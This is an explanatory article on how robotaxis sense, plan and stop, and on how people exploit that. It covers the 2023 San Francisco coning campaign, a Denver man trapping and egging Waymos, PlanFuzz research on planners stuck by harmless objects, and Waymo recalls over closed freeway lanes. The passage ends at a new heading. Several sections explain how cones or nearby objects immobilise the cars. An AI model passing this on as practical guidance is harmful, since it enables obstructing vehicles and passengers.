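# Attacks on robotaxis: traffic cones, vandalism and the weaknesses they exploit

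## How a driverless taxi senses, decides and stops

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with no human driver in the car. Companies in the United States and China run them as paid services, and some people have interfered with the cars ever since they reached city streets. They have placed traffic cones on the hood to make a car stop (known as coning), stood in front of the bumper, covered or smashed sensors, slashed tires and set cars on fire. A slashed tire will disable any car, but much of the rest works because a robotaxi stops very readily and has no driver to sort things out afterwards. Both facts follow from the design of the automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving.

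### Who runs robotaxis

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest American service. In November 2026 it filed two safety recalls that each covered 4,488 cars, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which relied on the car site Carscoops. Such recalls usually mean a software update, and they give a rough count of the fleet, since Waymo owns every car concerned and knows which software each one runs, as it explained in an earlier filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fleet has grown quickly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) listed 1,212 driving systems, though only those with software from before November 2024. By June 2026, a recall of fifth-generation systems alone covered 3,871, according to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration,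 the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026).

Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, according to the company's safety page. Of these, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The total at the end of March was 220.6 million, so the cars drove more than half a million miles a day from April to June. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data for the third quarter of 2026 to report about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, with no passenger on nearly half the miles.

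For now, Waymo's cars don't drive on freeways. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and the company then halted freeway driving nationwide, The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Tesla's service is much smaller but growing. By November 2026 it ran cars without a supervisor on board in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, but kept a safety driver in its cars around San Francisco. By October its cars had driven a little over 3.3 million miles unsupervised, roughly an eightieth of Waymo's total. Zoox, which Amazon owns, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. Baidu's Apollo Go, the best-known service in China, operates in more than ten cities. In August 2024 it had 400 cars running without staff on board in Wuhan. Pony.ai and WeRide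 also run services in China.

In 2023, Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company, had hundreds of cars between them in San Francisco, some with a safety driver and some without, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* by the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman (2024). On October 2 of that year, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, and Cruise no longer runs a service. The crash still matters for understanding how robotaxis work because Cruise commissioned an outside investigation of it. The published version has redactions, but it traces what the car's software did during the crash, down to fractions of a second.

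### What the sensors can and cannot do

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. They also have external microphones, mainly for detecting sirens. According to Waymo (2024), its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 meters.

The fifth-generation system is on the white Jaguar cars that most people picture. Waymo (2020) described a lidar system with a 360-degree view and short-range lidars at four points around the sides, but gave no totals for cameras or radars. Waymo (2026) added only that the new system has less than half as many cameras as the old. Electrek reported that the old system had 29 cameras and five lidars, which fits both of Waymo's descriptions. Electrek also wrote that the new system has fewer radars and 42 percent fewer sensors overall.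 Those two statements seem inconsistent, since a 42 percent cut implies that the old system had about six radars, the same as the new one.

| Sensor | Fifth generation | Sixth generation | Does well | Does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 29 (trade press) | 13 | Color, signs, traffic lights, detail at long range | Darkness, glare, rain, dirt or ice on the lens |
| Lidar | 5 | 4 | Distance and three-dimensional shape, by day or night | Color; heavy spray, rain and snow; very reflective signs |
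| Radar | About 6 (inferred) | 6 | Speed of moving objects, in any weather | Fine detail; in older designs, objects that stand still |

Only cameras can tell a red light from a green one or read a temporary sign. But they depend on outside light, and oncoming headlights can blind them, as Waymo's *Designed to deliver* (2021) acknowledges in an account of its trucks. Lidar emits its own light, so it works on a moonless night. Waymo's list of improvements to its lidar includes better performance in bad weather and less distortion near highly reflective signs, which suggests that both have been weaknesses. Radar is coarser, but it measures speed directly, and rain or fog hardly affects it.

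Some robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar because the three fail under different conditions. Waymo's sixth-generation cars clean their own cameras, and Waymo says they rely on lidar and radar where a camera's view is poor. It makes that claim about weather and road grime, but a person who covers a sensor on purpose can choose which one to cover and then go on to the next. Tesla's cars use eight cameras and no lidar, so they have less to fall back on when something blocks or dazzles a camera.

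### From a shape in the road to the brakes

Suppose a worker steps out from behind a truck into the middle of the street late at night, one of the situations that Waymo (2021) gives as typical of city driving. The cameras record a human shape if there is enough light. Laser pulses reflect off the worker and give the person's distance and outline, while the radar measures their speed.

Perception software combines these different kinds of data into a single list of objects, their positions and their likely movements. (Waymo treats predicting movements as a separate step, which it calls behavior prediction.) Perception includes sensor fusion, in which the software checks each sensor's data against the others'. A camera may pick up a stop sign that is only a reflection in a shop window or a picture in an advertisement on the back of a bus, and the lidar data can reveal the mistake. The list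 now has an entry for the worker in the street, along the lines of "pedestrian, so many meters ahead, crossing from the right".

The planner software uses the output of the perception software to choose the car's path and speed. It might steer around the worker, slow down or command hard braking. Then the cycle repeats with fresh data. The planner also has to allow for places the sensors cannot reach. Waymo's rule is that a car should not drive faster than its view of the road allows, so it slows before a blind curve even when perception has detected nothing.

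All this takes time, and the Cruise crash shows how little time a robotaxi can have. A human-driven car struck the woman first and knocked her into the robotaxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The software was no longer tracking her as a pedestrian. It detected only that something occupied the space ahead, which it was programmed to treat as a possible person. It ordered hard braking about half a second after she entered the lane, and by the moment of impact the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph, to 18.6 mph. Koopman calculates that braking instantly would have just avoided hitting her, but accepts that some delay is unavoidable in a real machine. A system that braked at every brief change in its sensor data would also brake when there was no hazard.

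Any such system can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can make an unneeded stop, when it is safe to drive on, or a missed stop, when it should stop but doesn't. Missed stops can begin in perception. According to Tiền Phong, a Waymo car in May 2026 correctly stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand, but cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The software did not retain the instruction, and the car set off and collided with another vehicle. Missed stops can also begin in the planner. The defect in Waymo's May 2026 filing was that, on faster roads, a car could detect possibly impassable floodwater in a lane and slow down without stopping.

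### The stopped state, and nobody to look

When an automated driving system cannot or should not continue, it brings the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. Stopping still carries risk, because a car halted in its lane blocks traffic and may be hit from behind. Pulling over clears the lane, but moving is safe only if the software has a correct picture of what is around and under the car.

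The Cruise car came to rest 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman, and about a twentieth of a second later it began to pull out of the lane with her underneath. The software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact. The car reached 7.7 mph before wheel slip triggered another stop. The only reason the investigators mention for the rule is the wish to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman suggests that months of public complaints about cars stalled in traffic lanes may have pushed the company toward clearing the road fast. He thinks it is unwise, at this stage of the technology, to let a car move by itself after such a crash.

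The alternative is to wait for a person, who is usually far away. In remote assistance, staff elsewhere respond to a car's requests for help or suggest a path, but don't steer it continuously. Cruise's center was in Arizona, several hundred miles from San Francisco. Its staff had no remote steering wheels and did not supervise the driving; they stepped in only when a car sent a request. On the night of the crash, the car sent one but began pulling over without waiting for the reply. The video clips that reached Arizona showed the first impact but not the dragging.

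Much of the interference with robotaxis depends on there being no driver who can get out. A taxi driver whose car has stopped for some odd reason can lift an object off the hood, wipe mud from a lens, or ask the man in front of the bumper what he wants. In a robotaxi only a passenger could do these things, but passengers have no training or duty to do them, and nearly half of Waymo's California miles are driven without one. Remote staff can talk to people near the car over a voice link, but they rely on the car's own sensors to see the street. If someone covers a camera, the staff and the software both lose its view, and somebody has to travel to the car. Cruise's local contractors reached the crash between 10 and 45 minutes after it happened. Having nobody at the car also makes it harder for staff to free one that is merely stuck.

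### Why stopping is the default

A short calculation explains why the software leans so heavily toward stopping. Let p be the chance that driving on causes harm, H the size of that harm, and S the cost of an unneeded stop. Driving on then costs p × H on average. Stopping costs S, but only in the cases where the road was in fact safe, and those have a chance of 1 − p. So the average cost of stopping is (1 − p) × S. The car should stop when driving on is the more expensive choice:

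p × H > (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p > S / (S + H).

Suppose a badly injured pedestrian counts as 1,000,000 units of harm and an unneeded stop, which annoys some drivers and makes a passenger late, counts as 100. The threshold for stopping is then 100 / 1,000,100, or about 1 in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any company, and a real planner need not contain this formula. But the threshold will be very low whenever an injury is counted as far worse than a delay.

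Someone can stop the car by slightly raising the software's estimate of the risk of driving on. On a clear street, that estimate might be 1 in 100,000. The average harm from driving on is then 10, well below the 100 for stopping, so the car proceeds. If something unusual appears on the hood or in front of the bumper, the estimate might rise to 1 in 5,000. The average harm is then 200 and the car should stop, even though the software still estimates a 99.98 percent chance that nothing bad would happen. Creating this doubt is easy and doesn't require breaking into the software or feeding it a false signal. Removing it is harder, because someone has to establish that the way is clear, and the car has no one on board to do that.

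A company could raise the threshold for stopping, but its cars would then miss more necessary stops. If one injury counts as much as ten thousand delays, that looks like a bad trade. Waymo claims that its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is the company's own comparison, and it does not separate the effect of caution from that of the rest of the system. But caution may be part of the reason for the lower crash rate, so no operator will reduce it lightly.

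The weaker part of the calculation is S. Stopping on an empty side street at three in the morning does almost no harm, but blocking the doors of a fire station could lead to a death. By August 2023, San Francisco's emergency crews had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. If S is 10,000 there, the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and the car should tolerate far more doubt before it stops. To do this, the software has to recognize where the car is and how stopping there would affect other people, and the company has to take into account harm that falls mostly on strangers.

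## A traffic cone on the hood

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted videos of people stopping robotaxis with traffic cones and invited others to do the same. The group campaigns for walking, cycling and public transit, and against cars in general. According to a press account quoted in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (Schneier, 2023), its members found the method by chance. A few of them were walking one night when they saw a driverless car standing still with a cone on its hood. They couldn't tell whether the cone had stopped the car or somebody had put it there to mark a car that had already broken down, so they tried it themselves and found that a cone did stop a car.

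### The Week of Cone

Safe Street Rebel announced its "Week of Cone" on July 5, eight days before the California Public Utilities Commission was due to vote on whether Waymo and Cruise could run paid driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco. The group wanted people to speak at the hearing as well as put cones on cars, and its video told them to check first that a car was empty (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Within days, one of the group's posts had about 4.6 million views.

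A reporter for Mission Local (2023) went out with four members on the night of July 8. Between 9:30 and 11 they stopped three cars, one from Waymo and two from Cruise. They avoided bus stops and cars in the middle of an intersection, and said they never took cones that were marking a real hazard. Kerr's radio report, *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, describes similar rules against coning on bus routes or coning cars with passengers. The passenger rule was hard to follow at night because the cars have dark windows. After a woman inside a Waymo swore at the group as they tried to cone it, they agreed to call "clear" once they were sure a car was empty.

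Nobody seems to have kept an independent count of the stopped cars. Around July 8, a member put the total at about a dozen, according to Phonandroid's *Des activistes paralysent des voitures autonomes avec des cônes de signalisation*. Members told Mission Local that they had stopped about ten on their best night and had sometimes caught the same Cruise car twice. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), which NPR (2023) dated August 26, gives a figure of "dozens" over a few months but no source for it.

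Cruise said that it ran 300 cars in the city at night, and Waymo said that it had about 100 out at any one time. Even on the campaign's best night, ten conings would have affected at most 2.5 percent of them, and members said that a company team could reach a car in as little as ten minutes. This is consistent with what Cruise told Taylor, that the campaign had little effect on its fleet. The city's transportation agency had its own complaints about stalled robotaxis but refused to endorse the protest, partly because coned cars held up the people behind them. The commission had been due to decide on July 13 but instead voted in August, 3–1, to let both companies expand.

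### What the companies said and left out

In a statement, Waymo called the group's "understanding of how AVs operate" incorrect. It also called coning vandalism and promised to report interference to the police. Cruise praised its free rides for night workers and its meal deliveries, then warned that obstructing its cars could cause congestion. SFist (2023) had at first been skeptical because the video consisted of clips two or three seconds long. It repeated Forbes's observation that both companies had avoided confirming or denying that a cone stops their cars. NPR later asked both companies why cones do this, and neither answered.

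There is little doubt that a cone on the hood stopped the cars. Mission Local's reporter was there when cars from both companies stopped, and Kerr described a Waymo sitting in the middle of the street with its side lights flashing after two people had put a cone on it and left. So Waymo almost certainly didn't mean that its cars would keep driving. It may have been objecting to the popular account of why they stop, or to the word "disabled", but its statement doesn't make this clear.

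Someone has to run up to the front of the car to place the cone, and a robotaxi will wait for a person standing there anyway. The cone matters once that person has gone, because it keeps the car from setting off as it normally would. The attack therefore depends on a stationary car not starting, which takes much less than making a moving car brake.

### Four possible explanations

Reporters in 2023 gave several explanations for the cone's effect, mostly in a confident tone and without naming an engineer. Kerr said that the cone confuses the sensors, as did Hope (2023) in *Self-Driving Taxis Targeted by Activists in San Francisco*. According to The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* (2023), it keeps the roof cameras and lidars from working properly. Mission Local wrote that the cars take cones as signs of an emergency, and Phonandroid wrote that the sensors treat the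 cone as an obstacle. In principle, one could tell these explanations apart by putting a box on the hood instead of a cone, or by putting the cone on the roof.

Suppose the cone is just an obstacle at zero distance. The planner looks for a path on which the car's outline touches nothing on perception's list of objects. Some laser pulses from a roof lidar hit the car's own bodywork, so the software has to recognize those reflections and leave them out of the list. *Lidar fault detection system*, a patent, describes software that compares reflections from a target on the car's exterior with earlier ones and treats a difference as a sign of a fault. A cone on the hood produces reflections where there is normally only air. If perception lists it as an object, it already overlaps the car's outline, so every path starts with a collision, even one in reverse, and the car waits. A box would have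 the same effect. So would something on the roof if a sensor detected it, which is less certain because roof sensors mostly point outward. A sheet of paper lying flat probably wouldn't matter.

Members of Safe Street Rebel suspected instead that the cone partly blocks the lidar on the roof. A robotaxi needs a way to check for blocked sensors, and Waymo has worked on this for years. A Waymo patent application, *Methods and Systems for Detecting Obstructions on a Sensor Housing* (Shotan, Wachter and colleagues, 2022), describes how a lidar can do it. A pulse that hits dirt on the lidar's cover comes back almost at once, while a pulse that gets through comes back later, from the street. If one section of the cover returns unusual early reflections and few late ones, something is probably stuck to it. The software can check whether the obstruction is on the cover or farther away by comparing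 how the same object appears through two sections of the cover, or to another lidar.

The response then depends on the kind of obstruction. Dirt triggers a spray, a jet of gas or a wiper. For something like a plastic bag, the lidar can wait in case the wind blows it away, or alert the rest of the system that part of the view is missing. *LIDAR occlusion detection methods and systems* (Karplus, Gassend and colleagues, 2024) covers another lidar method for Waymo, and *Detecting sensor occlusion with compressed image data* (Evans, 2022) covers cameras. The air puffs, wipers and other cleaning equipment described in Waymo's *A Fog Blog* (2021) are meant for droplets and road grime and could not move a cone.

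If the car stays stopped because its view is blocked, the object's size and position should matter a great deal. A tall box on the hood would work, but a low one wouldn't. A cone on the roof beside the lidar should work better than one on the hood because it would hide more. But the patent documents only partly support this explanation. Shotan and colleagues want the software to identify which sections of the cover are still clear, which would be of little use if any blockage stopped the car. And an alert about a missing part of the view doesn't keep the car stopped unless another part of the system decides that the loss is too great.

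The car might also recognize the cone correctly but respond to it wrongly. Driving software treats cones as markers of closed lanes. If the perception system detects a cone straight ahead but not that it is resting on the car, the planner may treat the lane as closed from the bumper onward. In that case, a plain box would not have the same effect, and neither would a cone on the roof, out of view of the forward cameras. This explanation has a weakness, because robotaxis routinely drive around cones. One cone in the lane ahead normally leaves room to steer past it or back away, and the car would have to start moving before its software could detect that this cone moves with it.

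A fourth possibility is a separate check for objects or people on the car. *Vehicle exterior surface object detection (2018)*, a US patent, describes one in detail. The check is meant for cars with no driver, where somebody might hang on to the outside for a free ride or use the car to carry their belongings, or a branch might fall on it unnoticed. In one version, the sensors watch the surroundings whenever the car is driving itself and look for things on the hood, roof, trunk or bumper only when it is stationary. The system may allow a grace period of 30 seconds to two minutes, so that someone who rests a shopping bag on the trunk doesn't immobilize the car. If the object is still there afterwards, the system can keep the car from driving, notify a control center, or send the car to a parking lot or police station where a person can deal with it.

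The idea of detecting objects left on a vehicle is older than robotaxis. The patent *System and method for sensing objects on surface of vehicle* covers detecting them on the roof, hood or trunk so that a human driver can act. If a robotaxi used such a check, a box on the roof would stop it as well as a cone on the hood. A patent shows only that somebody thought of a method, though, and neither Waymo nor Cruise has publicly linked a patent to coning.

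| Explanation | Large box on the hood | Cone on the roof | Sheet of paper on the hood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at zero distance | Car stays | Stays if a sensor detects it | Probably drives |
| Blocked view | Stays if the box is tall enough | Stays if it is close to the lidar | Drives |
| Cone read as a closed road | Drives | Drives | Drives |
| Check for objects on the car | Stays | Stays | Depends on how sensitive the check is |

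The explanations can also overlap. In the 2018 patent, a sensor may respond to a blocked view by reporting an object on the car, which would set off the object check.

### How much road the cone hides

Geometry can help show whether a blocked view is enough to keep a car from moving. The roof lidar might be 2.0 meters above the road, with a 0.7-meter cone standing 1.5 meters ahead of it on a hood 1.0 meter high, so that the cone's tip is 1.7 meters above the road. These are round numbers, not measurements of a particular car.

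A laser pulse that just clears the tip has dropped 0.3 meters over the first 1.5 meters, or 0.2 meters for every meter traveled. It reaches the road after

2.0 / 0.2 = 10 meters.

So the cone hides a strip of road that ends about 10 meters from the lidar. The lidar can still detect the road beyond that, and the cone blocks nothing at the lidar's own height, because those pulses pass above the tip.

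The strip is also narrow. A shadow widens with distance, but the pulses that travel farthest pass near the top of the cone, where it is thinnest. If the cone is 5 centimeters across at the tip and 30 at the bottom, the shadow at 10 meters is 5 × 10 / 1.5, or about 33 centimeters wide. At 5 meters, the pulses pass the cone 0.3 meters below the tip, where it is about 16 centimeters across, and the shadow is roughly half a meter wide. Closer to the car, the hood already hides the road. Even at its widest, the cone takes up about 11 degrees of the lidar's 360-degree view.

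The roof lidar could still miss a small child standing in that strip. Five meters from the lidar, the lowest pulse that clears the cone's tip is 1.0 meter above the road. It would hit an adult at about the waist but pass over a toddler or a dog. If the roof lidar were the car's only sensor, Waymo's rule against driving faster than the sensors can see would keep the car from setting off toward a spot where a child might be.

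But the car also has short-range lidars around its sides, and the vehicle in Shotan and colleagues' application has a sensor unit at the front as well as one on top. A lidar or radar at the front of the car sits ahead of the cone and below it, so the cone doesn't block its view of the road. Justia's *Patents Assigned to Waymo LLC* lists a system that uses close-in cameras with lidar for objects within a few meters of the car. Roof cameras also help. The cone would cast a shadow in the view of a camera mounted 30 centimeters to the side of the lidar, but 5 meters away that shadow would be about 70 centimeters from the lidar's, so each sensor would cover the other's gap.

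Another patent, *Systems and Methods for Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Occluded Sensor Zones*, describes a car that records whether a hidden zone is occupied and updates the record when an object appears there. The sensors could see the strip behind the cone until someone put the cone down, and a child who walked into that strip afterwards would first have to cross ground that the lidar still covers. A cone on the hood should therefore do little to reduce what a car with working front sensors can detect. The blocked view could still be why the car stops if the company set the self-check to react to any large obstruction, however well the other sensors covered the gap.

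### Weighing the explanations

According to The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones*, the group claimed in its videos that any relatively large object on the hood would stop a car. It recommended cones because they are easy to find and unlikely to do lasting damage. If the claim is true, the cars can't have been stopping only because they treated the cone as a sign of a road closure. But the article repeats the group's claim without describing a test of any other object. In the cases reporters watched, the object was always a cone.

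Research on other software makes the claim believable. Bell, a writer at the University of California, Irvine, describes a study in which cardboard boxes and bicycles at the side of the road made open-source driving software stop permanently. The study shows that an object needn't look like a cone to keep a driverless car stopped, although it didn't involve Waymo's or Cruise's software and the objects were beside the road, not on the car.

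The timing is evidence against an object check with a long grace period. In the scene KQED describes, the side lights began to flash as soon as the cone was on the hood, whereas the shortest wait suggested in the 2018 patent is 30 seconds. A company could, however, choose a shorter wait or none.

It would also help to know what happens when someone removes the cone. KQED and Phonandroid imply that the car stays stopped only while the cone is on it. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), a technician has to come and reset the car. If removing the cone is enough, the software is probably responding to what the sensors detect at that moment, as it would with any obstacle. The need for a reset would suggest that the cone triggered a fault that persisted after the cone was gone, which would better fit a self-check or an object check. None of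 these reports describes anyone removing a cone and watching what the car did.

The obstacle explanation and the object check seem most likely, because both fit the claim about large objects and neither requires the car to lose much of its view. But there is little evidence, and Waymo's cars may have stopped for a different reason from Cruise's.

People also disagree about whether coning exposes a fault. In a comment under Schneier's post, Brad Templeton, a longtime writer on driverless cars, called it "hardly a security flaw", since the companies had designed their cars to be extremely cautious in the early years and to stop if anything was wrong. Clive Robinson, another commenter, replied that the car has no way to remove the cone, so anyone can easily exploit this. Both are partly right. A loose cone can slide off a moving car into the path of a cyclist, so neither a human driver nor a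 robotaxi should set off with one on the hood, but the robotaxi has no driver to take it off.

### Whether it still works

No dated public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows whether a cone on the hood still stops a robotaxi. The well-documented cases are from 2023.

The most similar recent case is in Denver, where a man repeatedly trapped Waymo cars with cones and threw eggs at them, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026), published in November 2026. He put the cones on the road, so the case doesn't show what a cone on the hood does. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, writes that the man blocked the cars' cameras, but also describes him stopping the cars with his Toyota and then placing cones around them. In a 2025 criminal case, someone allegedly put a cone over a sensor dome, which is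 a different kind of interference because it covers the sensor itself.

Since the Week of Cone, Cruise's cars have gone, and Waymo has updated its software many times and introduced its sixth-generation cars. Templeton expected driverless cars to become more tolerant of strange things over time, and this may have happened. Some of the older hardware is still in use. A crash report published by NHTSA (2026) describes a Waymo Jaguar driving itself through San Francisco in January 2026. Waymo's whole fleet is now about 18 times the 250 cars it had a permit for in 2023, so people have far more chances to try the trick and film it. The lack of recent videos could mean that the trick has stopped working, but it could just as well mean that people lost interest once the joke was old and the commission had voted.

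## Cones in the road: stopping for them and driving through them

It is easier to explain why a cone in the road stops a robotaxi than why a cone on the hood does. The cone in the road covers no sensor, and the car identifies it correctly. The car stops because its planner keeps clear of cones, so anyone with a few cones can exploit this. This is a semantic denial of service, an attack that makes a car stop or abandon its task by placing a real, harmless object in its path, which the car perceives correctly. Waymo's cars have also made the opposite error, driving between cones that closed a freeway lane.

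### The Denver eggings

Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026 and had more than 100 vehicles there by late November. In the first weeks of service, a man began trapping them. According to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he stopped in front of Waymo vans and SUVs in and around downtown, took orange cones from his trunk and placed them around each vehicle "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". He threw eggs at the vehicles, sometimes from his own driver's seat, and left in a silver Toyota Corolla. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that he sometimes left the cones in place, with the Waymo still boxed in.

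A Waymo investigator told a Denver detective that the company had recorded about 30 incidents involving the same suspect. Waymo reported seven of them to the police and asked for criminal charges. Tangermann's claim that the man egged Waymos seven times in October alone looks like a misreading of those seven cases, since the police report dates from October.

The Corolla stops the Waymo, as any car parked across its path would, and the cones keep it there once the man has stepped away or driven off. Tangermann writes that Waymo's cars are programmed to interpret cones as no-go zones, but names no source. The software might instead treat them as ordinary obstacles. Either way, if the cones stand close enough on every side, the planner can't find a path that avoids them.

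At least one of the trapped cars had a passenger, Jeff Hunley, who was on his way to the Union Station neighborhood when the man attacked his Waymo. Hunley filmed the attack on his phone. He told The New York Times that he was more shocked than scared and that the man probably hadn't noticed him, according to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site that retold the newspaper's story. By contrast, San Francisco's coning group had tried to check for passengers first.

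The Corolla belongs to a fleet that Lyft drivers can lease, which led several reporters to suspect a grudge against driverless competition. But nobody has publicly identified the man, so that motive is a guess.

### Whether egg counts as damage

Denver prosecutors at first declined to bring a case. Deputy District Attorney Philip Reinert found criminal charges inappropriate and called it a civil matter, which left Waymo free to sue. Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the office, told The Denver Post that the man had committed no crime because the eggs had done no damage.

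Waymo said the eggings had cost it money because it had to take the cars out of service and have them professionally cleaned. Most accounts put the total at about $2,000, which would be about $67 per incident for 30 incidents, or $286 if it covers only the seven that Waymo reported. HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a summary of a Daily Mail story, puts the cleaning cost at about $800 per incident. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since 30 cleanings at that price would cost $24,000.

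Even the lower total may be enough for a prosecution. HeadTopics reported that Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, argued that Waymo's losses probably meet the threshold for criminal mischief. Prosecutors would have to prove that the man knowingly damaged someone else's property, and the cost of fixing it would be important evidence. The dispute is therefore about whether a mess that washes off counts as damage if the owner has to pay to have it cleaned.

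The district attorney's office later softened its position. Jablow told the news site Denverite that it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way "to make this behavior stop". On December 3, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still looking into whether the man had committed a crime worth prosecuting. The police had photos and video of him and knew which company owned the car, but his name was still not public.

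The prosecutors' public statements cover the egg-throwing but not the trapping of the robotaxis. A cone leaves no mark on a car, so a test based only on damage would not cover someone who blocked robotaxis but threw nothing. HeadTopics mentions obstruction or tampering as possible charges but doesn't name any official who has proposed them.

The eggings don't seem to have turned the city against Waymo. City officials and police mentioned the case to a council committee in a presentation about other self-driving vehicles due to arrive in Denver. Mayor Mike Johnston called Waymo a "good egg" and said it had worked well in the city.

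### Harmless objects that stop a planner

The idea of trapping a car with its own rules is older than the Denver case. In 2017 the artist James Bridle made *Autonomous Trap 001*, as an artwork and not a test of a robotaxi, by pouring two rings of salt around a car, a broken line on the outside and a solid line on the inside. Drivers may cross a broken line but not a solid one, so a car that always obeyed road markings could enter the trap but not leave it.

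Later examples involved working robotaxis. In 2024 a man in Arizona filmed Waymo cars stopping for the stop sign printed on his T-shirt. This is a borderline case of semantic denial of service, because the cameras captured the sign's shape and lettering correctly but the software apparently did not detect that it was on a shirt. In Santa Monica, California, people living near a Waymo charging site obstructed the cars in a dispute over noise.

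Wan and colleagues looked for such weaknesses systematically in *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), the study behind Bell's account of cardboard boxes and parked bicycles. Their tool, PlanFuzz, uses fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for failures. PlanFuzz searches for harmless scenes that make a planner stop the car for no good reason. Ordinary fuzzing would miss these stops because it looks for software crashes, and the planner's software keeps running normally.

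PlanFuzz therefore needs a definition of a wrong stop. The researchers wrote rules, which they call planning invariants, for particular driving situations. One might be that a car following its lane should keep going if every added object is off the road and standing still. The tool then adds objects to a scene, within limits that keep them physically possible and harmless. If the planner breaks the rule by stopping, PlanFuzz records a flaw.

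Random placement of objects alone would take too long, because a stop may depend on several conditions in the code being true at once. PlanFuzz measures how close each scene comes to meeting them. Suppose the planner stops when the space beside the car falls below 1 meter. A box that leaves 3 meters and a box that leaves 1.2 meters both let the car drive on, but the second is much closer to causing a stop. PlanFuzz keeps the second scene, changes it slightly and tries again.

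Wan and colleagues tested three planners from two open-source driving projects, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, and found nine previously unknown flaws. They also used simulation and data recorded from a real vehicle to study how someone could exploit such flaws.

Two boxes beside an empty road show how a flaw of this kind can work. Take a lane 3.6 meters wide, a car 2.1 meters wide, and a box standing 0.3 meters outside each edge of the lane. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the study.) The gap between the boxes is 4.2 meters, so the car could pass with more than a meter to spare on each side. But the planner also keeps a safety margin around every object, in case the object moves or perception has misjudged its position. If the margin is 1.2 meters, each box takes away 0.9 meters of the lane:

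3.6 − 0.9 − 0.9 = 1.8 meters.

The remaining gap is narrower than the car, so the planner classifies the lane as blocked. With only one box, the gap would be 2.7 meters and the car would drive on. Because the boxes never move, the planner gets the same result each time it recalculates, and the car waits indefinitely on a road that any human driver would consider clear.

It would be better to shrink the margin only as the car slows, because a smaller margin at every speed would bring a fast-moving car closer to a box that a child is about to step out from behind. At walking pace the car can stop almost at once, so a margin of 0.5 meters might be enough. Each box would then take away only 0.2 meters of the lane, and the car could creep through the remaining 3.2 meters.

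Wan and colleagues found the nine flaws in versions of the software that both projects have since changed. But the study shows that a planner can get stuck even when its list of objects is correct, so better sensors alone would not have freed these cars.

### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in the Phoenix area drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and entered a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six events the next day, according to the company's recall filing as quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a freeway lane.

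Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said the Waymo "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Waymo decided on June 8 to recall the software in its 3,871 fifth-generation cars.

Five cars made the error in one day in Phoenix, and seven did in one day in the Bay Area. The cars in each area probably met the same closure, though the public accounts don't confirm this. When one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but robotaxis with the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes until the company changes the software or keeps them away from the place.

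Waymo began updating the cars on June 16 to detect construction zones and avoid entering them, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the regulator's recall data. Freeway driving resumed on June 25.

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways and called its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three cars that had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on separate occasions, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Another Waymo had tried to get around a highway patrol car during a traffic break, in which an officer drives slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind.

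Shortly after the ban, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes and another over officers' hand signals. It said the closed-lane problem, which the June update had evidently not fully fixed, had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was still working on a remedy.

### Why a car can stop for one cone and pass a row

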